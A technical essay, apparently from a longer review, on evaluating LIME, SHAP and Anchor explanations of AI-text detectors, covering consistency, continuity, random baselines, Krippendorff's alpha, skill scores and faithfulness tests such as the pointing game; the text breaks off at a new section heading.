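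The two earlier examples show the effect of dividing by the change in output, using plain differences instead of percentages. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and all four scores halve, the scores move by a distance of 0.11, so the ratio is 0.11/0.20, or about 0.5. When "In conclusion" becomes "In short", the score of "vital" moves by 0.20 while the probability moves by 0.01, so the ratio is 20. Both pairs of explanations are correct, but the second would count as a serious failure by this measure. Internal activations might reveal that the detector has switched to other evidence, but companies rarely give access to them.

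A worst-case search is also unreliable when the explainer is random. Suppose repeated LIME runs on one document have an average similarity of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A researcher tries 40 edits that have no real effect and keeps the one whose explanation is least similar to the original. On average, that similarity will be about 0.28. The edit looks damaging only because the search selected the lowest of 40 random draws, and a longer search would make it look worse. Researchers can guard against this by explaining the selected edit again with several new seeds and reporting the average similarity.

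Burger and colleagues raise this kind of doubt about an earlier attack by Ivankay and colleagues on explanations of text classifiers. The design of that attack may have made the explanations look less stable than they were. Burger and colleagues refer to their group's 2023 study, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, which examined how much LIME's explanations of texts vary from sampling alone. That study also used a different search, designed to favor changes to words with low importance in the explanation.

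This choice is sensible because replacing the top word of an explanation forces the explanation to change, which proves nothing. If an attack replaces a word that supposedly has no influence and the top words still change places, the explainer has either underestimated that word's influence or added noise. The same group's later attacks on LIME had success rates from 8% to 100% depending on the similarity measure, so even a careful search doesn't give one clear answer.

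An attack on a text detector's explanations would need a stricter definition of a harmless edit, because the detector may treat synonyms such as "vomit" and "puked" very differently. The search would tend to find these replacements because they change the explanation most. Many of the apparent failures would then be correct explanations of a detector that was relying on different evidence after the edit. Filtering by the detector's score would remove only some of these cases.

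### Continuity in other text classifiers

The closest comparison to the detector study is a thesis on another classification problem in which readers can't easily check the evidence. Guettl (2023), in *SHAP in Fake News Detection*, applied SHAP to BERT models that label short news items as true or false. BERT is the model from which RoBERTa was developed. Guettl replaced about 10% of the tokens in each text with words suggested by BERT and computed the local Lipschitz estimate, using embeddings to measure the distance between texts. The largest value was 4.808 on one dataset, LIAR, and 0.7237 on the other, Fake News. (One table in the thesis has these two numbers the wrong way round.)

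Guettl considers these results promising, and they compare well with those of Naylor and colleagues. Naylor and colleagues found maximum values of 21 and 32 for explanations of a transformer, the same type of neural network as BERT, and values between 0.1 and 2.1 for simpler models. But they used a different transformer and explained it with gradient-based methods, not SHAP.

They also looked only at edits within a distance of 0.25. Guettl found no edited texts that close and widened the limit to 0.75. The wider limit alone can improve the result. If an edit changes the explanation by 0.3, the ratio is 1.2 at a distance of 0.25 but only 0.4 at 0.75. Guettl acknowledges that both the wider limit and the selection of texts could have affected the comparison.

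Guettl was selective, keeping only texts with at least 15 sufficiently close edits. A third dataset, of film reviews, was dropped because the software produced no edited versions, even with up to 20 minutes per review. An earlier replacement method had often inserted placeholder tokens that BERT reserves for future vocabulary. The detector study's method, which uses T5 to replace a single token, is much easier to apply to longer texts.

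The classifier was also less accurate on LIAR, the dataset where SHAP's worst case was more than six times as large. It was right only 56% of the time. A model that has learned little may respond erratically to small edits, and an accurate explanation of it would be erratic too. It isn't possible to tell from Guettl's numbers whether this happened or SHAP itself was unstable.

Guettl had almost no earlier results on text to draw on. Of three papers listed as sources for continuity measures on text, one evaluated explanations written as sentences, Guettl could find no continuity test in another, and the third did not report the measure for its text data.

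Other studies use "stability" for comparisons between different documents. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) measured how much the ten most important words overlap for two similar documents. LIME's overlap, measured with the Jaccard index, was 1.44% on film reviews, 4.40% on posts that might contain hate speech, and 3.52% on news articles. Two lists of ten words that share one word have an index of 5.3%, so LIME's lists for film reviews shared about one word for every four pairs of documents.

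This is far below LIME's continuity of 0.478 on the Guo detector, but the two numbers measure different things. Two separate film reviews may have few words in common, and their explanations can't share a word that appears in only one review. The best explainer in the comparison, which Vo and colleagues developed themselves, reached only 6% to 7%, or slightly more than one shared word. Readers can use these figures to rank the explainers, but they can't judge whether any of them is stable without knowing the highest overlap the documents allow.

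A more recent measure has a similar limitation. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares SHAP scores across all pairs of texts with the same label. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a BERT classifier of sentences from film reviews, the average similarity fell from 0.1349 to 0.1199 after the researchers replaced words with synonyms.

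The fall is about 11%, but it doesn't measure how much any one explanation changed. A paraphrased sentence could keep almost the same scores as its original while becoming less similar to other sentences. The low starting value is also expected, because "a moving story" and "wonderful acting" are both positive for different reasons. Sakib and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure includes the explainer's own noise. Comparing each sentence with its own paraphrase would be a more informative test of continuity.

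*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more targeted way to study text detectors with edited texts. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and a detector can use these features to classify text. The researchers had Google's Gemini model rewrite texts to remove one chosen feature. They measured how much that feature weakened, how much the other active features changed, and how much the detector's score changed. They compared the change in score with the effect of setting the feature to zero inside the system.

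Such measurements would address the main weakness of the label check. If an edit changes the explanation, a researcher could check whether the features behind the verdict also changed, which would justify the new explanation. If those features stayed the same, the new explanation would be suspicious. The method needs access to the detector's internal features, so it would not work for a detector that returns only a label and a probability.

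## What a random explainer is for

A random explainer assigns importance scores without consulting the detector. Researchers use it to find out what stability score an uninformative explanation gets, because other stability scores are hard to judge without that figure. If two explanations of an essay share two of their ten top words, the professor can't tell whether this is good until she knows how many words two random lists would share.

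### How much agreement chance produces

With many measures, the answer depends on the length of the document. The table gives the average agreement between random explanations for the range of lengths in the detector study:

| Measure | 50 words | 100 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared by two top-10 lists | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Jaccard index of these lists | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| RBO with $p = 0.9$, all words ranked | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
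| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cosine similarity, scores between 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pearson, Spearman, Kendall, alpha | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same overlap can be stronger evidence in a long document than in a short one. Two random top-10 lists share three or more words in 6% of cases if the document has 100 words, but in 31% if it has 50. An explainer that is no better on short texts can therefore look more consistent on them.

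Chance alone can produce a high cosine similarity, here 0.75 out of a maximum of 1. All the scores are positive, so the two lists point in roughly the same direction whatever the words are. If positive and negative scores were equally likely, the average similarity would be 0.

Krippendorff's alpha already corrects for chance, so independent random scores should get an average alpha of about 0 at any length. Alpha for a single document varies around that average. For two random explanations of 100 words, its standard deviation is 0.1. For five, it is 0.03, because alpha then averages over ten pairs.

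A random explainer is a useful check on the program that computes the scores, even when the measure is alpha, for which chance is always 0. If a random explainer scores far from 0, that result needs an explanation.

### Why the random scores fell below zero

In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, random explanations got an alpha of −0.167 for consistency and −0.139 for continuity. In the paper, 0 means agreement by chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement. But there is no reason to expect lists of random numbers to disagree systematically.

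Schoenegger and colleagues don't discuss these values, but a simple model, inferred from the published numbers, reproduces them. Suppose the random explainer draws a score between 0 and 1 for every word, with all values equally likely, and then gives the whole list one random sign. Some explanations would then be all positive and others all negative. This could happen, for instance, if a program drew positive scores and treated them as evidence for a randomly chosen label.

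Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. If one of them is made negative, the average rises to 7/6, which is exactly 1 more. The two quantities in interval alpha are therefore

$$D_o = \tfrac{1}{6} + q_o, \qquad D_e = \tfrac{1}{6} + q_e,$$

where $q_o$ is the share of opposite signs when one compares two explanations' scores for the same word, and $q_e$ is the share of opposite signs among all pairs of scores in the pool. (This assumes a long document.)

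The easiest case is two explanations. Half the time they have the same sign, both shares are 0, and alpha is 0. Otherwise every comparison between them involves opposite signs, so $q_o$ is 1. The pool is half positive and half negative, so $q_e$ is only 1/2, and

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1/6 + 1}{1/6 + 1/2} = -0.75.$$

The average of 0 and −0.75 is −0.375.

Alpha is negative because the pool also contains pairs of scores from the same explanation, and these always have the same sign. Opposite signs are therefore rarer in the pool than in the comparisons between explanations, which makes the explanations look more different than expected by chance.

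With five explanations, as in the consistency test, there are 32 equally likely combinations of signs:

| Split of the signs | Combinations | $q_o$ | $q_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.164 |
| 3–2 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.186 |

The weighted average is −0.167, the published value. The continuity test compares six explanations, one of the original document and five of its edited versions. The test for contrastivity in the master's thesis compares two. The model comes close to the published random score in all three tests:

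| Test | Explanations | Model, long document | Model, 100 words | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5 | −0.167 | −0.166 | −0.167 |
| Continuity | 6 | −0.138 | −0.137 | −0.139 |
| Contrastivity | 2 | −0.375 | −0.372 | −0.362 |

The continuity figure of −0.139 is an average over the detectors. It was −0.137 for both RoBERTa detectors and −0.144 for DetectGPT. The DetectGPT value is further from the model's prediction than chance would explain with 305 documents. Some documents having fewer than five edited versions in the DetectGPT test could explain the difference, but this is a guess.

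If the model is right, the study used the interval version of alpha, though the paper doesn't state which version it used. Ordinal alpha would give random scores of −0.150 for consistency and −0.125 for continuity, and nominal alpha would give about 0, so neither fits. This supports the earlier estimates, which assumed the interval version. Under the same model, five edited versions are more likely than four. Schoenegger mentions four in a table of the thesis and five in the text, but four would give a random continuity score of about −0.167.

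Three matching numbers are good evidence but not proof, because another procedure might produce similar values. Schoenegger and colleagues have released their code, and checking it would show which procedure they used.

### Reading the results from the right zero

An explainer should be compared with an alpha of 0, because the signs that push the random scores down have nothing to do with how LIME, SHAP or Anchor work. This matters most for DetectGPT, where all the consistency values are low. LIME's alpha of 0.023 is barely above true chance, though it looks like a clear improvement next to the −0.167 for random scores. If alpha is a share of variance, only about 2% of the variation in LIME's scores reflects real differences between words.

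The average alpha of 0.023 is probably not due to chance, because random explanations would move the average over 305 documents by only about 0.002 in either direction. LIME seems to pick up something about DetectGPT, but far too little to help someone reading a single explanation.

The choice of baseline also changes how the explainers compare. SHAP's consistency on DetectGPT was 0.084. That is about a third further than LIME from the chance score of −0.167 (0.251 against 0.190), but almost four times as far from 0.

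In the contrastivity test, the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. When the label of a document changed, LIME's alpha for the shared words was −0.02 on the Guo detector. The explanations before and after the change seem to have a good deal in common if that score is compared with the random score of −0.362, but nothing in common if it is compared with 0.

The study's ranking of the explainers survives, since moving the zero shifts all of them equally.

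### Skill scores

Some measures have no built-in correction for chance, and some don't even have an upper limit. The local Lipschitz estimate, for example, can be any number from 0 upwards. Weather forecasters have long handled a similar problem with skill scores, which place a forecast on a scale between a reference forecast and a perfect one. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied this idea to explanations of neural networks that assign simulated temperature maps to decades. The formula is

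$$S = \frac{A - A_r}{A_p - A_r},$$

where $A$ is the explainer's result, $A_r$ the random explainer's and $A_p$ the perfect result. A skill score of 0 means that the explainer did no better than random, and 1 means that it was perfect.

For the Lipschitz estimate, the perfect result is 0, so the formula becomes $1 - A/A_r$. If an explainer has an estimate of 2 and the random explainer has an estimate of 20, the skill score is 0.9. Bommer and colleagues drew new random scores every time they called the random explainer, even for nearly identical maps, so their reference has no stability.

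On one of the two networks, every explainer had a skill score between 0.85 and 0.93 for robustness, the paper's term for continuity. The differences are larger than these scores suggest. An explainer with a score of 0.85 has 15% of the random explainer's instability, and one with 0.93 has 7%, less than half as much. When every method easily beats the random explainer, the comparison shows that they are all better than noise but doesn't help much in choosing between them.

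The random explainer's scores must also be on the same scale as the real one's. Halving all of an explainer's scores also halves its Lipschitz estimate. In the example above, this would raise the skill score from 0.9 to 0.95 without making the explanations any more stable. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling every explanation to the same overall size before comparing them.

Alpha is already a skill score. If one takes the observed disagreement $D_o$ as the result, the expected disagreement $D_e$ as the reference and 0 as the perfect value, the formula gives

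$$\frac{D_o - D_e}{0 - D_e} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = \alpha.$$

Applying the formula to alpha a second time, with the study's random explainer as the reference, would correct for chance twice and inflate the weak results:

| Consistency | Alpha | Skill score measured from −0.167 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Solaiman | 0.204 | 0.32 |
| LIME, Guo | 0.179 | 0.30 |
| Anchor, DetectGPT | 0.097 | 0.23 |
| SHAP, DetectGPT | 0.084 | 0.22 |
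| LIME, DetectGPT | 0.023 | 0.16 |

### Paired tests and stronger baselines

A skill score estimates how much better an explainer is than chance, but the difference could still be luck if the researcher tested only a few documents. *IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) uses a paired t-test to check this for images. The method divides an image into segments and replaces those the explainer ranks as most important with the average colour of the dataset. The network's score for the correct class should fall faster than when the segments are chosen at random. The test is paired because it compares the explainer and the random choice on the same image, so it doesn't matter that some images are easier to classify than others.

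The result of comparing an explainer with a random one depends heavily on the measure. Rieger and Hansen tested one simple gradient-based explainer on forty images. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explainer were no better than random, was 0.0000036 when they removed whole segments and 0.04 when they removed the equivalent number of single pixels. The explainer and the network were the same in both tests, so the second measure was worse at detecting that the explanations contained information.

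The same test would work for stability. A researcher would compute alpha for the explainer and for a random explainer on each document, then test whether the differences average more than zero. But a small p-value doesn't mean the explainer is good. With 305 documents, even LIME's alpha of 0.023 on DetectGPT would probably pass the test.

Random scores are also easy to beat. Rieger and Hansen therefore added a second baseline, an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using the network. They applied both baselines and six explainers to a network that classifies skin diseases. Higher scores are better:

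| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.2 |
| LIME | 23.2 |
| Saliency maps | 25.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 29.2 |
| Edge detector | 30.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 33.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 35.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 35.3 |

All six explainers beat random choice, but three did worse than the edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. A doctor would have learned more from the edge detector than from those three about which parts of the image mattered to the network. Rieger and Hansen caution that they trained this network on a small dataset and that the result needs more experiments. On ordinary photographs, only LIME failed to beat the edge detector.

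An equivalent for text might score words by how rare they are, or give high scores to the first words of each sentence. If such a rule did as well as SHAP, SHAP's scores would add little to what the professor could learn from the essay alone. The comparison is fair only in tests of faithfulness, because the rule would get a perfect score for consistency.

### Comparing with the reversed explanation

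A single random explanation is a poor reference because it may happen to be unusually good or bad. One can average over many, but each has to go through the same evaluation as the real explanation, which takes a long time if the evaluation queries a slow model. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) proposes comparing an explanation with its own reverse instead. The reverse reassigns the same scores so that the word with the highest score gets the lowest, the word with the second highest gets the second lowest, and so on.

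For the sentence "In conclusion, sleep is important for health", with the invented SHAP scores from earlier, the result is as follows:

| Word | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| In | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| conclusion | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| sleep | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| is | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| important | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| for | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| health | +0.04 | +0.04 |

If $q$ is any measure of quality, the Quality Gap Estimate is

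$$\text{QGE} = q(\text{original}) - q(\text{reversed}).$$

A large positive gap suggests that the order of the words matters and that the explanation's order is roughly right. A gap near zero suggests that the explanation is about average, even if $q$ itself is high. Reversing an explanation twice restores it, so for every explanation with a gap of 0.3, another has a gap of −0.3. The gaps of all possible explanations are therefore centred on zero.

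Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested the method on two small datasets, Avila and Glass, whose examples have ten and nine features. With so few features, they could evaluate every possible ranking, 3,628,800 for each Avila example and 362,880 for each Glass example. They measured quality by how strongly the model supported its prediction when it received only the top-ranked features. They checked whether the gap puts explanations in the same order as this quality measure, and Kendall's $\tau$ between the two orders averaged 0.70 for Avila and 0.74 for Glass. Comparing each explanation with random ones instead took more than six draws to match this. With Spearman's correlation, the reversed explanation did better than up to four random draws on Avila and up to five on Glass.

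The reversed explanation raised $\tau$ by 0.09 over a single random draw for a classifier of newsgroup posts, less than the 0.21 gain for handwritten digits. A better reference can't help much if the faithfulness measure is noisy. With a measure known to give different results from run to run, the gain was below 0.01.

This evaluation makes random baselines look worse than they have to. Subtracting a random explanation's quality can change the order of two explanations only if each gets its own random draw. A researcher who compares SHAP, LIME and Anchor on one document can use the same random draws for all three, which subtracts the same number from each result and keeps their order the same. The reversed explanation is more useful when someone has a single explanation and wants to know whether to look for a better one.

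The method also doesn't carry over to consistency. On the two RoBERTa detectors, SHAP returns the same scores in every run, so the reversed scores are also the same in every run. Alpha is therefore 1 for both and the gap is 0, which would make SHAP's perfect consistency count as average. Eiras-Franco and colleagues mention changing the sign of every score as a simpler way to reverse an explanation, but interval alpha stays the same when every run's scores change sign, so the gap would be 0 for any explainer. They left measures of robustness out of their comparison with random explanations because these measures evaluate the explainer, not a single explanation.

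### How to build a random baseline

Shuffling real explanations is a good way to get random ones for stability tests. For LIME, a researcher would assign the ten scores from each run to ten randomly chosen words of the document. This preserves the number, sizes, and signs of the nonzero scores, so any difference in alpha comes from which words received them. For Anchor, the researcher would replace each rule with a random rule of the same length. Each run needs its own shuffle, because applying the same one to all runs would leave their agreement unchanged.

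For a fair comparison, the shuffling in a continuity test should involve only the words that all versions of the document share, because alpha is computed only from those words. If the explainer gives every occurrence of "the" the same score, the random version should too. Otherwise it has more independent scores than the real explanation, and its results vary too little.

A positive score should always mean the same thing, for example that the word pushed the detector towards "machine-generated". Some programs instead report scores towards whichever label the detector predicted. DetectGPT can change its label from one run to the next, and with these programs that would flip all the signs. The scores 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 would become −0.16, −0.12, −0.08 and −0.04, and alpha between the two lists would be −0.75, although they contain the same information.

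The SHAP software library also includes a random explainer for benchmark comparisons, which draws scores from a normal distribution. Each word's score gets its own sign, so alpha should average about 0, unlike in the detector study. The explainer can instead return the same random scores for every explanation, but those scores would agree perfectly, so they are unsuitable as a chance level for stability. Neither option imitates LIME's format, in which most words have a score of zero.

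One shuffle per document is not enough to show how far chance results spread. A thousand shuffles cost almost nothing, because they reuse scores that the explainer has already computed and don't query the detector. The researcher can then report the range that contains 95% of the shuffled results. Approximate ranges for alpha are:

| Explanations compared | 50 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.28 to 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
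| 5 | −0.09 to 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

These ranges assume that alpha varies symmetrically around 0, which is roughly true for SHAP but not for short rules. With one-word rules and a 100-word document, two random rules match only 1% of the time, giving an alpha of 1. The shuffles reproduce this asymmetry without a formula.

The ranges also matter to someone with only one document. LIME's average alpha on the RoBERTa detectors was about 0.19. If the professor runs LIME twice on a 100-word answer and gets this value, she can't tell whether the agreement means anything, because random scores produce values in the same range. With five runs, the same value would be well outside the random range, so she would know that the scores are not pure noise, although most of their variation would still be noise.

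## Whether a stable explanation is a faithful one

An explainer could give the first word of every document a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0. Five explanations of the same essay would be identical, so its consistency would be perfect. Editing a later word would not change the scores, so its continuity would be almost perfect. A random explainer with a fixed seed would also be perfectly consistent, because it would draw the same scores in every run. Neither explainer uses the detector, so the professor couldn't learn from them why the detector flagged the essay.

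An explanation can also be faithful but unstable, as in the earlier example, where replacing "In conclusion" with "In short" left the label the same but changed what the detector based it on.

### What poor consistency rules out

Consistency does have some bearing on faithfulness if the detector is deterministic. Each word then has one correct score by the explainer's own definition, such as its exact Shapley value. Over many runs, the explainer's error for that word has two parts:

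$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{average score} - \text{correct score})^2 + \text{variance between runs}.$$

A consistency test measures only an explainer's variance. The first-word explainer has no variance, so all of its error is bias, which the test misses. SHAP's Partition Explainer has the same problem to a lesser degree when its fixed tree divides a phrase's credit unevenly.

Poor consistency limits how faithful a single explanation can be. If $\alpha$ is the share of the variation in scores that repeats from run to run, the correlation between one run's scores and the correct ones can't exceed $\sqrt{\alpha}$. For LIME, this limit is 0.42 on the Guo detector and 0.45 on the Solaiman detector. For SHAP, it is 1 on both, so SHAP's consistency doesn't show how faithful it is. Poor continuity implies no such limit, because the correct scores may change when the document does.

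### The pointing game

A test of faithfulness has to involve the detector. Schoenegger and colleagues used two such tests, including a pointing game that Poerner and colleagues devised in 2018. For this game, Schoenegger's team cut the documents into sentences and joined random sentences into hybrid documents, which usually contain both human and machine text. The detector labels each hybrid document, and the explainer scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from a sentence whose true origin matches the label. Anchor's rules don't rank words, so its score is the share of words in the rule that come from matching sentences.

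| Explainer | Guo | Solaiman | DetectGPT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.812 | 0.631 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Anchor | 0.681 | 0.492 | 0.596 | 0.589 |
| Random | 0.635 | 0.484 | 0.577 | 0.565 |
| LIME | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.631 | 0.546 |

Random scores can get more than 0.5 because a detector tends to choose the label that fits most of the text. Suppose a hybrid document has five equally long sentences, each equally likely to be written by a human or a machine. The more common label covers 69% of the text on average. If the detector always chooses that label, a randomly chosen word matches it 69% of the time.

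The random score of 0.484 on the Solaiman detector suggests that its labels depended little on which group was larger. This makes the pointing game harder to interpret for that detector, since the test assumes that the label depends on the matching sentences. SHAP's score of 0.631 suggests that there is still some connection between the label and those sentences.

SHAP is clearly ahead of the random explainer. Anchor's lead is less certain, although Schoenegger and colleagues report it as significant. On the Solaiman detector, they give a p-value of 0.003 for a lead of 0.008, or two or three documents out of about 300. A lead that small could easily be due to chance, so the p-value is hard to explain.

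LIME's score on the Solaiman detector is significantly below the random one (p = 0.004), though its average score is not (p = 0.143). Sampling noise can't explain this low score, because noise would only pull LIME towards the random score. Something else must have led LIME to favour words from the wrong sentences, but the study doesn't identify it.

The pointing game also depends on knowing who wrote each sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against using correct labels to test faithfulness, because such labels bring in human ideas about what the model ought to do. A detector might treat a phrase in a human-written sentence as a sign of machine writing, and an explainer that correctly highlighted the phrase would then score a miss. Schoenegger and colleagues reply that a classifier with much better than random accuracy can be expected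 to rely mostly on text from the class it predicts. This defence is reasonable for the Guo detector, which is right 99% of the time, but weaker for DetectGPT, which is right 74% of the time.

### Removing the highlighted words

The other test masks an explanation's top words and checks whether the detector's label changes. If the verdict was correct, accuracy starts at 100% and should fall quickly. If it was wrong, accuracy starts at 0% and should rise. These are the changes after masking ten words, in percentage points:

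| Explainer | Fall for correct verdicts | Rise for wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.2 | 75.1 |
| SHAP | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| LIME | 46.9 | 57.3 |
| Anchor | 28.3 | 100.0 |

In Schoenegger's thesis, masking ten random words had more effect than masking the ten words that SHAP or LIME scored highest. Schoenegger nevertheless states in the abstract that SHAP beats the random baseline in both faithfulness tests. SHAP may have been ahead with fewer words masked, but the thesis's table, which gives the results for ten words, doesn't support the claim.

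The masks themselves may explain the result. If ten masks made every document look machine-generated to the detectors, whichever words they replaced, accuracy would fall by about 55 points for the correct verdicts and rise by about 80 for the wrong ones, given the mix of human and machine texts among the verdicts. The random explainer's figures are close to both. If the masks instead made every document look human-written, accuracy would fall by about 45 points and rise by about 20. So masking probably pushed many documents towards "machine-generated", and if any ten masks have this effect, the test is weak evidence of which words mattered.

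*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effect of an intervention on the input, and the intervention must be valid. For masking, this means the model must have been trained on masked text. RoBERTa was originally trained on text with masked words, but its later training as a detector used complete documents. Pythia, the scoring model in the study's version of DetectGPT, was never trained on masked text.

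Anchor's figures are hard to compare with the others. Its rules can be much shorter than ten words, and the paper doesn't explain how the test treats a rule with too few words. If the test masked only the words in the rule, it changed less of the text for Anchor than for the other methods. If it dropped the shorter rules, Anchor's 100% may come from a few documents.

Anchor also looks for words that are enough to preserve the label, not for words whose removal would change it. These are different properties. Imagine a detector that starts at a probability of 0.50. It adds 0.30 if a text contains "conclusion" or "overall" (or both) and 0.10 if it contains "important". A text with all three words gets 0.90:

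| Word | Exact Shapley value | Output without this word | Output with only this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| conclusion | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| important | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Removing "conclusion" has no effect, because "overall" is still there. An explanation that highlights "important" therefore does better in a removal test. In a test that keeps only the highlighted word, "conclusion" does better, and it also has the higher Shapley value. SHAP can therefore do poorly in a removal test even when it has computed its scores correctly.

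Comprehensiveness is the drop in the detector's score after removing the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low value for sufficiency. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" leaves several choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare, and that these choices have to be justified by the setting. At the professor's hearing, comprehensiveness would test whether the verdict would have been different without a certain phrase, while sufficiency would test whether that phrase alone was enough for the verdict.

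Some tests favour an explainer by design. One example is checking whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. SHAP is built to have this property, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such methods pass trivially.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, show how easily the choice of test can decide the winner. They compared three explainers on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the output. Marg replaces the word with others that BERT considers likely. HEDGE keeps a span of text and pads out the rest. The comparison used three versions of a perturbation test, and higher scores are better:

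| Explainer | Delete important words | Replace important words | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each explainer scores best on the version of the test that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure the similarity between two explainers instead of faithfulness, and that researchers shouldn't use them for comparisons. This conclusion goes a little far, since the model's response to a deleted word is a fact about the model. But a good result in one version doesn't carry over to the others. In the detector study, the test used masks, as LIME and SHAP do, while Anchor uses a language model's rewrites. Despite this advantage, LIME and SHAP didn't beat random scores.

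### Stability and faithfulness side by side

The pointing game is the more informative of the two faithfulness tests here. The next table sets each explainer's lead over random scores in that game beside its stability:

| Pairing | Consistency | Continuity | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Guo | 1.000 | 0.896 | +0.177 |
| SHAP, Solaiman | 1.000 | 0.812 | +0.147 |
| SHAP, DetectGPT | 0.084 | 0.081 | +0.058 |
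| LIME, DetectGPT | 0.023 | 0.265 | +0.054 |
| Anchor, Guo | 0.316 | 0.367 | +0.046 |
| Anchor, DetectGPT | 0.097 | 0.129 | +0.019 |
| Anchor, Solaiman | 0.135 | 0.135 | +0.008 |
| LIME, Guo | 0.179 | 0.478 | −0.030 |
| LIME, Solaiman | 0.204 | 0.439 | −0.082 |

The two most stable pairings also have the largest leads, but the other pairings don't follow this pattern. LIME does worst on the Solaiman detector, although its continuity there is the fourth highest in the table. On DetectGPT, LIME is ahead of random scores even though its consistency is the lowest.

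An explainer can do well in the pointing game with almost no consistency. If it highlighted a random word from the sentences that match the label in each run, it would always score a hit, but its runs would rarely agree. LIME's lead on DetectGPT may also be due to chance. It amounts to about 16 documents out of roughly 300, and a simple binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

Over all nine pairings, Spearman's correlation between the lead and stability is 0.24 for consistency and 0.22 for continuity. With nine points, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. Without SHAP's two results on the RoBERTa detectors, the correlations become −0.61 and −0.68, which aren't significant either. The pairings also aren't independent, since they involve only three explainers and three detectors. They are enough to show that a more stable explanation isn't always a more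 faithful one, but not how often that is the case.

A study of film reviews gives similar results for a much simpler classifier. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, measured faithfulness as the correlation between the scores of altered words and the resulting change in the classifier's output. They varied how many of the most common words the classifier could use:

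| Explainer | Words available | Repeated runs | Similar inputs | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| LIME | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| SHAP | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| SHAP | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The stability scores are perfect in every row, while faithfulness ranges from zero to nearly perfect. The lowest faithfulness values need some caution, because random scores had a faithfulness of −0.82 with ten words, which suggests that the measure is unreliable with so few words. The test on similar inputs was also lenient, since random scores received between 0.67 and 0.85 on it.

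### Contrastivity as a check on explainers that never change

The first-word explainer would fail a test that requires its explanations to change. Contrastivity is such a test. Schoenegger and colleagues took the documents whose new endings had changed the detector's label and checked whether the explainer gave the ending credit for the change. Each pair of documents goes through two checks:

| Explainer | New ending scores higher than old ending | New ending scores higher than shared opening |
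|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.799 | 0.774 |
| LIME | 0.598 | 0.587 |
| Anchor | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| Random | 0.486 | 0.498 |

Each number is the share of pairs that pass a check, and the checks compare average word scores towards the new label. The first-word explainer would get 0 on both checks, because the only word it highlights is in the opening. A random explainer with a fixed seed would get about 0.5.

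SHAP's high scores fit the earlier finding that its explanations respond to a change of label. Its results were between 0.73 and 0.96 on the RoBERTa detectors and only about 0.6 on the noisier DetectGPT. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels of the two checks, but this hardly affects the reading for SHAP.)

A faithful explainer can fail the comparison with the opening. Suppose a detector labels an essay "machine-generated" because of a stock phrase in its last sentence, and the new ending is neutral. The label changes to "human-written" because the phrase is gone, but the strongest remaining evidence for that label may be in the opening. The comparison with the old ending handles this case better, since a neutral ending still counts more towards "human-written" than the stock phrase did.

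Anchor's scores are low partly because its explanations are short rules. A rule may contain no word from either ending, which can produce a tie in the comparison between endings, and a tie counts as a failure. If all the rule's words are in the opening, Anchor also fails the comparison with the opening.

### Whether the explanations helped people

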